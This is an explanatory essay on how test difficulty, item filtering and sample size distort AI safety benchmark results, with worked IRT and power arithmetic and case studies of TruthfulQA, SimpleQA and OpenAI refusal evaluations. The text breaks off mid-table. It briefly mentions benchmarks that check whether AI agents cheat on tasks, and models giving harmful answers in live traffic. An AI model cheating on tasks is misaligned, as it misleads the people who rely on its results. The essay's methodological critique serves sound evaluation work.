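# How the choice of task difficulty shapes what AI safety benchmarks conclude

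## How the difficulty of a test sets the gap it shows

AI safety benchmarks are standardized tests of how AI models behave when they could do harm. A typical benchmark has a few hundred prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 requests for harmful material, which a model should refuse. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which a model should answer. Other benchmarks check whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, or whether an AI agent cheats when it cannot finish a task honestly. AI companies publish the results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them.

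An item is a single prompt, question or task in a benchmark. Conditions are the things a benchmark compares. Most often these are two models, but they can also be one model with and without a defense, two attack methods, or two groups of people in a trial. A score on its own means little, so people draw nearly all their conclusions from a benchmark by comparing conditions.

A test can show a difference between conditions only if some of its items can produce different scores. If every model refuses every request, or every model fails the test, the scores are equal even if some models are safer than others. Benchmark designers therefore write harder questions, strengthen the attack, allow more attempts or raise the share of harmful cases until the scores differ. They usually have good reasons for these adjustments, but the adjustments also affect how large a difference looks, whether it appears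 at all, and sometimes which condition scores better. The statistics behind this come mostly from educational testing and experimental psychology, and most of them are simple enough to work out by hand.

### One gap in ability on three tests

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the properties of test items together, from the record of who passed what. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, trace to work by Frederic Lord in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968. It gives the chance that a test-taker passes an item as

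P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The number b is the item's difficulty, the ability level at which a test-taker passes half the time. The number a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near that level. "Ability" here means whatever trait makes a test-taker more likely to pass. On a benchmark of harmful requests, that trait is a tendency to refuse, which need not involve any skill.

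Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and every test item has a discrimination of 1. The gap in ability stays at one unit throughout this example, and only the difficulty of the test changes.

| Difficulty of the items | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap in points | Weaker model's failures per failure of the stronger | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −3 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
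| b = 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 1.6 | 1 |
| b = 6 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1 |

On the easy test, the weaker model fails almost three times as often as the stronger one, but their failure rates differ by only about one percentage point. The company selling the stronger model could truthfully advertise the first figure, and its competitor could truthfully reply with the second. On the middle test, the gap in points is about twenty times larger, but the weaker model fails only 1.6 times as often. On the hardest test, both models fail nearly every item, so the ratio of failures is almost exactly 1, although the stronger model still passes 2.7 times as many items.

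When nearly everyone passes a test, or nearly everyone fails it, the scores barely show real differences between the test takers. Psychologists call the first case a ceiling effect and the second a floor effect.

Only the last column stays the same as difficulty changes. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and under this model their logarithm is a(ability − b). Subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's cancels the difficulty b and leaves the discrimination times the gap in ability. Log-odds are therefore attractive for comparing results across tests of different difficulty, but b cancels only for individual items, not for total scores. Suppose half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 6. The two models then score 49.4% and 50.6% overall, and the gap in log-odds computed from those totals is about 0.05 instead of 1. An average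 score near 50% does not prove that a benchmark has a useful difficulty, because it can come from a mix of items that every model passes and items that every model fails.

Fisher information measures how much one item adds to an ability estimate. In the two-parameter model it equals a² × P(pass) × P(fail), where a is the item's discrimination, and it peaks where ability equals difficulty. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the peak is 0.25. If a model fails such an item only once in a thousand tries, the information drops to about 0.001, so it takes about 250 of these items to match one whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The most informative items change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability climbed steadily during training, and tracked which questions in HellaSwag, a commonsense test, were most informative about it. These were very easy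 questions at the start and very difficult ones at the end.

### What difficulty cannot do by itself

The stronger model leads in every row of the table because each item's curve rises with ability. This gives the stronger model a better chance of passing each item, and therefore a higher expected total. Changing the difficulty can widen the expected gap or shrink it to almost nothing, but cannot reverse it as long as all the answers depend on a single ability and the same item curves apply to both models.

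Luck can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one, especially on a very easy test. On a test of 100 items at difficulty −3, the weaker model beats the stronger one about 13% of the time and ties with it another 22%. On 100 items at difficulty 1.5, it wins less than once in a thousand tests. A surprising ranking on a very easy benchmark may therefore be noise, and testing on more items would show whether it is.

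If a reversal persists as more items are added, another possible explanation is that the benchmark draws on several abilities. For example, suppose half the items in a test are harmful requests that a model should refuse and half are harmless requests that it should answer. Model A has ability 2 at refusing and 1 at answering, and model B has the opposite profile. If the harmful requests have difficulty 1.5 and the harmless ones −3, model A scores 80% and model B scores 69%. If the two difficulties are swapped, model B wins by the same margin, even though the models and the mix of topics are the same. Both models get nearly all the easy items right, so the gap comes mostly from the harder half of the test. This could happen in real benchmarks, since Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, needed three abilities rather than one to describe the results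 of eight safety benchmarks.

Selecting items for how well they separate models can make a benchmark worse. *Item discrimination: When more is worse*, a paper on educational tests, warns that very high discrimination can be a sign that an item is also sensitive to a second, unwanted trait that correlates with the ability of interest.

The other explanation is a weakness specific to one model. In the earlier example, the two models have abilities 1 and 2 and the items have difficulty 1.5. If every item also happens to involve a weakness that lowers the stronger model's effective ability by two units, that model passes 18% of the items, while the weaker model still passes 38%. A test designer can produce this result unintentionally by keeping the items that one model got wrong.

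### Comparing two gaps

Many safety results compare two gaps rather than two scores. For example, an evaluator adds a defense to two models and reports that it helped one more than the other. Task difficulty affects this kind of comparison more than a comparison of two scores, because it can reverse the finding even when a single ability determines every score.

Suppose a defense adds one unit of ability to each of two models, raising model A from 1 to 2 and model B, which was safer to begin with, from 4 to 5.

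| Difficulty of the test | Model A, without and with the defense | Model B, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5 | 38% → 62% (24 points) | 92.4% → 97.1% (4.7 points) |
| b = 4.5 | 2.9% → 7.6% (4.7 points) | 38% → 62% (24 points) |

The defense appears to help model A five times as much as model B on the easier test, but to help model B more on the harder one. The result also depends on how the benefit is measured within a single test. At difficulty 1.5, model A gains far more points, but the defense removes 39% of model A's failures and 61% of model B's, so model B appears to benefit more when measured by the share of failures removed. In log-odds the two models benefit equally, because the example was set up that way.

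In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described this problem for memory research. He imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in one condition than in the other. Researchers care about recall only as a sign of the quality of the stored information, which they cannot observe, so whether the larger drop means faster forgetting depends on how the two are related. Loftus drew four possible curves linking that quality to the chance of a correct answer, all consistent with the data. With two of the curves, forgetting is faster in the condition with the larger drop, with another the difference in forgetting disappears, and with the last it reverses.

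Under the test Loftus proposed, such a finding survives every change of scale only if it involves a crossover, where the order of the conditions changes. If a defense makes model A safer and model B less safe, or if A is safer without the defense and B is safer with it, no change of scale can make the defense's effects on the two models equal. If the defense helps both models and the same model is safer with and without it, the claim that it helps A more depends on the scale.

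Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisited the argument 33 years later with an example that Loftus had suggested to them. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60. Researchers tend to know about ceilings and floors, but Wagenmakers and colleagues treat these as symptoms of a wider problem and show that conclusions can conflict well away from both ends of a scale. They also reviewed citation records, textbooks and a year of articles in one journal, surveyed students and faculty, and concluded that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of the issue. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, went further and argued that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design like the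 one in the table is always uninterpretable. The three effects are one for each factor and one for their interaction.

Loftus assumed that a percentage matters only for what it reveals about something hidden, which may not hold in AI safety. A company that serves millions of requests may care about the percentage itself, because each failure is a harmful answer to someone. In that case percentage points are the right scale, and a defense that prevents more harmful answers is more useful. But the number of harmful answers depends on the requests people send. An evaluator who compares results in percentage points therefore needs prompts as hard as those the model will receive in use, and a test tuned to separate models does not supply them.

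Researchers can make a related mistake when they compare groups of people rather than defenses. In the early 1970s, Loren and Jean Chapman were studying disordered thought in schizophrenia. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly, hoping to find a specific defect. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short 1984 retrospective, the Chapmans recalled being puzzled by the field's contradictory findings. They had explained in a book and an article of 1973 that a general deficit produces its largest gaps on tasks with high reliability and high variance, and that such tasks tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. Patients who were equally impaired at everything would therefore seem to have a special problem with whatever those tasks measured. The Chapmans wrote that "a surprisingly large number" of published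 findings were artifacts of this kind.

Suppose that the items at difficulty 1.5 in the first table test whether models give away chemical recipes, and the items at −3 test whether they write abusive messages. The weaker model is one unit behind on both, but it trails by 24 points on recipes and by one point on abuse, so its developer might well conclude in a system card that it has a chemistry problem. The Chapmans' remedy was to match tasks on difficulty and reliability before comparing the deficits. This is hard to do, and *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, a later simulation study, found that one measure they had suggested for the purpose was inadequate.

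### Why evaluators need harder tests

Given these hazards, it might seem best to test models only on a random draw of real requests. For rare failures the cost is prohibitive. The standard calculation asks how many prompts each model must answer so that a real difference of a given size has an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant at the 5% level. That 80% is the power of the comparison. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the answer is approximately

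n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose that one model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and another on 0.05%. Telling them apart takes about 47,000 prompts per model. If harder prompts raise the failure rates to 40% and 25%, it takes about 150 per model. The first model's odds of failure are twice the second's in both cases, so the underlying difference is the same under the two-parameter model, but detecting it with the harder test takes roughly a three-hundredth as many prompts. For the two models in the first table, the formula gives about 1,500 prompts each at difficulty −3 and about 60 at difficulty 1.5.

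This is a sound reason for tuning a test. A tuned test can show with little effort that a difference exists and, if one ability is at work, which model is ahead. Estimating the size of the difference on ordinary requests requires a further assumption, that ordinary items discriminate as sharply as hard ones. If their discrimination is half as large, the doubled odds shrink to a factor of 1.4, and the safer model would fail on 0.07% of ordinary requests instead of 0.05%. If it is twice as large, the factor grows to 4 and the safer model would fail on 0.025%. An evaluator cannot determine which of these is right from the hard test alone. Testing a safeguard that has to pick out rare harmful requests among harmless ones adds a base-rate problem, because a test with an unrealistically large share of harmful cases gives a wrong estimate of how often the safeguard's alarms are correct.

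Current benchmarks are small by this standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used suites. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The calculation assumes that one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to half as many. XSTest, with 250 prompts, would detect this difference 14.9% of the time. The figure is 18.7% for HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and 22.6% for AdvBench. The largest suite, a 2,100-question version of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, reaches 59.3%. Reaching 80% takes 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 if the evaluator tests only for a change in one direction. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power. Whether a suite is large enough therefore depends on its difficulty, meaning how often models fail it.

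These figures describe designs, and Kaur did not run any models to get them. The harm rates are assumptions, and the eight suites measure different things, such as excessive refusal in XSTest and knowledge in SafetyBench. Kaur acknowledges both points, which make the exact percentages less useful than the general picture.

Often only one model is tested, and it produces no harmful answers. By an old rule of thumb, zero failures on n independent prompts give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the model's failure rate. This is because a model that fails with probability p on each prompt gets through all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. For a perfect record on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, and for 2,100 prompts it is one in 701. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts would have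 a perfect record on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur does not think this makes benchmarks worthless, and the arithmetic supports that view. For a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs only 299 prompts to keep the risk of a falsely clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A clean run on 520 prompts is also stronger evidence than a single observed failure about whether the true rate is 1% or half that. Below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and for still rarer harms a clean run provides almost no evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, and calculates that when the choice is between a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 and half that rate, a clean run on all of them would not even halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

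Real tests are weaker than this because their prompts are not independent. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts that vary one template. If each family has 25 members and outcomes within a family are correlated at 0.1, the test provides only as much information as one with 29% as many prompts, all independent. Repeated sampling can also make the count hard to interpret. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported 4 problem cases among 328 prompts in the model card for Claude 2. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot work out from the card the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

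Part of Kaur's analysis applies directly to the strength of attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as good a sign of safety as a clean run on roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts, at a harm rate of one in a thousand. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how the table's lesson applies to red-teaming, where an attack that beats every model is as useless for comparison as one that beats none. Evaluators who report only how often an attack succeeds omit half of what readers need, which is how often it would succeed against an acceptably safe model.

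The remaining problem is where the prompts come from, and adding more of them does not solve it. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test. It does not limit the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test prompts represent real requests, because all the failures could occur on requests that the test never samples. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Low similarity to those queries is expected in a test of deliberate misuse. Such a test may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

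### When a benchmark stops separating models

As models improve and the items stay the same, scores on a well-tuned benchmark drift toward its ceiling, which AI researchers call saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The distinction matters because the next advance may again separate models that are clustered at a low score.

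Researchers measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or coding. Only a few, such as TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench, concern safety. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical error of that gap. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Saturation was high or very high (0.7 or more) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high (0.9 or more). Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, although only four benchmarks had private questions.

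The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the study adjusts for test size. Tests in the sample range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues computed the error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, thus counts as a test of about 22. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92. With all 500 problems in the formula, the index would be about 0.14, which falls in the "low" category, even though the gap between the first and fifth models would still miss the usual threshold for significance. In the study's own sensitivity check, using the full number of items barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count.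 The finding that larger tests are less saturated also calls for some caution, since the number of items is part of the formula.

If every leading model passes a valid test, the models can do what it tests, and Akhtar and colleagues count this kind of saturation as genuine progress. On a safety benchmark, saturation would mean that no leading model still complies with the benchmark's requests. But nearly equal scores near the ceiling don't prove that models are equally safe, because one model can fail three times as often as another even when both score above 98%.

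The study's recommendations for benchmarks that can no longer separate models include larger tests and harder items. Near the ceiling, making the items harder takes much less effort than making the test larger. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, the top five models were spread over 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22. Regularly updating a benchmark with new questions does not guarantee such a spread. On LiveBench, which replaces its questions to keep them out of training data, the top models scored around 79%, within about one point of each other, and the index was 0.99.

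## TruthfulQA: questions kept because one model failed them

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that test whether a language model repeats popular falsehoods, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wanted to catch errors that models learn by imitating text from the web. Where that text often repeats a myth, a model that imitates it well will repeat the myth too. They called these errors imitative falsehoods and expected larger models, which imitate better, to produce more of them.

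TruthfulQA's questions were written in two batches. For the first, the researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and put each one several times to the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned about the model to write another 380 questions, called "unfiltered" because they did not test them on it.

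Lin and colleagues tested four families of models in several sizes and judged the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that warned against common myths, with truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

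How models of different sizes ranked depended on the type of question. Lin and colleagues changed a few words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, originated. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions.

### Filtered and unfiltered questions

The model used for filtering was also the largest in the comparison, so the filtering alone could have made the largest model look worst. The paper's appendix gives each model's average truth score on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones. The average on the filtered questions can be calculated from these scores and the number of questions in each set. The table shows these averages on a scale from 0 to 100 for two of the model families. GPT-Neo/J is a variant of GPT-3 with different training data.

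| Model and number of parameters | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered | Answers both true and informative, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 33.0 | 28.8 | 37.8 | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.9 | 30.3 | 31.6 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 38.5 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 10.3% |
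| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.1 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 18.2% |

The largest GPT-3 scores 7.3 points below the next largest on the filtered questions but 2.6 points above it on the unfiltered ones. The 2.6-point gap is about ten questions, which is within the noise. The final drop in GPT-3's scores as model size increases therefore comes entirely from questions kept because the largest model failed them.

Most of the broader decline remains on the unfiltered questions. GPT-3's score falls by 9.4 points from the smallest model to the largest on these questions, compared with 14.4 on the filtered ones. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-Neo/J falls by 9.7 points, but GPT-2 and UnifiedQA fall by only 3.1 and 4.8, which is too little to be confident about with 380 questions.

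Lin and colleagues knew that their questions might exploit quirks of GPT-3, but they cited the decline in GPT-Neo/J, a family they had not filtered against, as evidence against this. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, similarly argues that the filtering would naturally lower the largest GPT-3's score but that other families show the same pattern. This defense is reasonable, although GPT-Neo/J is not fully independent evidence. Its training data resembles GPT-3's, so the two are likely to share failures, and its largest model scores 5 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones.

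Lin and colleagues also used software to paraphrase the questions, and the scores barely changed. This makes odd wording an unlikely explanation for the decline, but the selection remains because each paraphrase tests the same myth that the model repeated. The unfiltered questions also reflect GPT-3's failures, since the people who wrote them had just learned what it got wrong. The published scores do not show how much this way of choosing and writing questions contributed to the decline.

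The scoring rule affects TruthfulQA's conclusion at least as much as the filtering does. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which received full marks for truth, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. When answers must be both true and informative, the largest model scores higher than the smallest in all four model families. The 2021 results therefore support the claim that larger models asserted more falsehoods on questions of this kind, but not that they gave fewer useful true answers.

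### The size trend after 2021

In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues added multiple-choice results for three newer models: Gopher, InstructGPT (a GPT-3 trained further on human preferences) and a model from Anthropic. At the largest sizes, all three improved as they grew, but very slowly. A straight-line projection put an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters at 48%, compared with 95% for people, although Lin and colleagues expected actual progress to be faster. Anthropic's model improved with size only after extra training to behave as if it had been given a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, its scores fell as it grew, as those of earlier models had.

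The trend later reversed more generally. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test of honesty, describes larger models as doing better on TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by TruthfulQA's creators announcing a two-option version of the test, reports the same. It adds that scores now seem to rise with size even in base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, though the creators were unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that training models to act as assistants makes them more truthful.

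The reversal creates a different problem, because a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on tests of this kind rise with general capability. Truthfulness still seems distinct from other safety traits, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found it to be a separate statistical factor, nearly unrelated to how strictly a model refuses requests.

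High scores on the two-option version also call for some caution. *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 audit, describes a simple classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, using six surface features such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Removing 314 of the 790 answer pairs brought the classifier close to chance but largely preserved the ranking of 14 models (rank correlation 0.915). These surface cues are therefore a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the ranking.

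### Why selection on failure is biased

The largest GPT-3's poor showing on the filtered questions is an example of a general bias. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of a pool of 10,000 prompts, and each fails the same prompts every time it is tested. Their failures are unrelated, so both models fail 100 of the prompts. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps the 1,000 prompts that A failed. A then fails the whole test and B fails 10% of it, although the two models are equally good. Keeping B's failures instead would reverse the result.

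The bias can also rank a worse model higher. If B failed 15% of the pool, more than A did, it would still fail only about 15% of the prompts kept because A failed them, and so would score much better than A.

Now suppose that failures are random, and each model has a 10% chance of failing any prompt on each try. The evaluator again keeps the prompts that A failed, but reruns A on them. A and B each fail 10% of them. The bias disappears because A's first failures had nothing to do with the prompts themselves. It would return if the evaluator reused A's original answers, since the prompts were chosen because those answers were failures.

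Real models fall between these extremes. Let f_A and f_B be the chances that A and B fail a given prompt on a fresh try, and suppose both average f over the whole pool. If the evaluator tries A once on each prompt, keeps its failures and runs both models afresh, the expected gap between their failure rates is

gap = [variance(f_A) − covariance(f_A, f_B)] / f

The variance is large when A fails some prompts reliably and others hardly ever. In the first example it is 0.09 and the covariance is zero, so the gap is 0.09 / 0.1, or 90 percentage points. If failures are purely random, the variance and covariance are both zero, and so is the gap. If A instead fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, and B's failures are unrelated to A's, the gap is 40 points. The covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If they have the same failure rate on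 every prompt, the covariance equals the variance and the gap is zero. A test built from A's failures is therefore fairest to A when the models it is compared with have similar weaknesses.

Rerunning the model therefore only partly removes the bias. Lin and colleagues collected new answers for their final scores, and they had removed only the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly every time, which is a looser filter than keeping only the questions it consistently failed. The largest GPT-3 still scored half as high on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones. The same bias can arise when a company builds hard refusal prompts from an old model's failures and then compares that model with its successor.

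### Evidence from other filtered tests

Researchers who study language understanding had been selecting questions this way for several years, mainly because models kept saturating their benchmarks. They call the practice adversarial filtering and the model used to select questions the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effects of filtering by applying it to four existing datasets, with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. They partly trained each adversary on the task and fitted many simple classifiers to its internal representations of the questions. They deleted the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few such questions were left. Finally, they tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

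Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Filtering against a model also lowered that model's score more than it lowered other models' scores. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking on the test filtered against it, and none rose.

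The rest of the ranking was also unstable, which could be due to selection on failure, the floor effect, or both. After the two sentence-inference datasets were filtered against strong adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on them, so a few answers could change a model's rank. On the other two datasets, which tested commonsense reasoning, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

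Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger adversary models left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these questions may be genuinely hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer. Filtering raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. If 3% of reference answers are wrong and a model appears to fail 10% of the questions, up to 30% of its apparent failures could be due to wrong reference answers.

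Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to the incentives that filtering creates. A new model can top a filtered benchmark by making different errors from the adversary, even if it makes no fewer, because the benchmark leaves out the questions that would reveal them. Researchers could therefore gain by avoiding the adversary's training data, so that their model's mistakes differ from the adversary's. Filtering also removes questions that test skills the adversary has mastered, though a later model might lack those skills.

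The main defense of the method is that it finds real weaknesses. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a sentence-inference test for which people wrote examples to fool a model, but another person had to be able to classify them correctly. The writers were not experts, yet they were "remarkably creative" at finding weaknesses, and the models became more robust over three rounds of collection. When a person gets an example right and a model gets it wrong, the failure is real no matter how the example was found, and developers can learn from it.

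That defense works for claims about one model's weaknesses, but it does not make comparisons between models fair. When Phang and colleagues tested models on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model the writers had tried to fool scored markedly below what random guessing would score. The evidence on tests written by people is more limited than the evidence on automatic filtering, because Phang and colleagues had only two such datasets and few adversaries to study.

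Bowman and Dahl suggest using adversarial methods more fairly, by comparing how hard it is to find valid examples that each of several systems fails. Every model then faces a search aimed at its own weaknesses. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and never using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a test is. They also suggest filtering against a diverse group of models. This may spread the disadvantage, but it would not resolve disputed answers.

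### SimpleQA

OpenAI used a milder form of selection for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This filter is much weaker than requiring all four answers to be wrong. If each model independently had an 80% chance of answering correctly, a question would still pass 59% of the time.

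Wei and colleagues recognized that the questions might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, and the researchers concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. The scores support that conclusion, but they cannot show how much the selection affected the gap between the two companies' models. Measuring that effect would require both models' scores on similar questions collected without the filter.

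Selection against OpenAI's models would tend to lower GPT-4o's score, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead in total correct answers. It could explain part of Claude's lead on the questions each model attempted, of which Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-4o still had more correct answers overall because it declined only 1% of the questions, while Claude declined 35%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, correcting wrong answers and removing near-duplicates. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When they had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that models from three companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had all answered incorrectly.

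Correcting and removing flawed questions made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues finally dropped 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. This lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. It scored highest of the tested models on both the original and the revised benchmark, so the new selection did not create its lead. Selecting questions with models from three companies avoids singling out one of them, but a model from a fourth company could still gain an advantage by failing on different questions.

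## OpenAI's and Anthropic's harder refusal tests, compared with real traffic

AI companies also build tests from prompts that their models got wrong, and they use the results when deciding whether to release a new model. OpenAI's older refusal test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, consisted of requests that the company's policies forbid, such as those for hateful content or illicit advice. OpenAI's models scored almost perfectly on this test, so in 2025 the company introduced a harder one called Production Benchmarks. It uses conversations from real traffic, which tend to be longer and less straightforward than the old prompts.

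OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on both sets for two models that anyone can download. On the Standard set, both generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. On Production Benchmarks, they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini, although gpt-oss-20b did worse on violent illicit behavior. A reader who saw only the Standard results would think the three models were about equally safe.

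A ceiling effect may have hidden a real difference between the models on the Standard set. But the gap on the harder set, Production Benchmarks, could also have been widened by the choice of test cases. OpenAI said in an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card that it built the set around cases its existing models handled badly. If o4-mini was one of those models, this put it at a disadvantage against the two new models, just as selecting questions it had failed lowered the largest GPT-3's score on TruthfulQA.

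The addendum also warned that error rates on the set are "not representative of average production traffic". In August the company had described the same conversations as more representative of production data than its earlier tests. Both descriptions can be true, because the conversations resemble ordinary ones in form but contain far more failures.

This kind of selection favors new models, so a new model that does worse than its predecessor deserves attention. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored lower than its predecessor on hate (83.9%, down from 88.3%), harassment (74.7%, down from 81.5%) and sexual content involving minors (90.1%, down from 95.3%). OpenAI judged the model comparable to GPT-5 overall, with "light regressions" on harassment, hate and sexual content.

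The changes in real use were larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports failure rates measured in ChatGPT traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful answers rose threefold, from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, while the score on the hard hate prompts fell by about four points. Harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000, and sexual content involving minors from 2.4 to 9.4.

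Scores on the hard set also differ between publications. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 93.0% on violence in its own card but 85.5% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and that the tests vary. This 7.5-point difference is larger than most gaps between successive models, so only scores from the same card are worth comparing.

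### Hard and representative prompts in the GPT-5.4 card

The GPT-5.4 card, published in March 2026, no longer includes the Standard set. It reports results on the hard prompts and on a new test that uses representative ones. For the new test, OpenAI took a broad sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each, and graded the answers automatically.

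OpenAI estimated from this test that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one violation in 2,100 answers. On the hard prompts, the model violated the policy in about one answer in five, roughly 450 times as often.

The table shows failure rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on both tests, next to the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured in live traffic.

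| Category | Hard prompts | Representative prompts, per 100,000 | Live traffic, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 55.9 → 46.6 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
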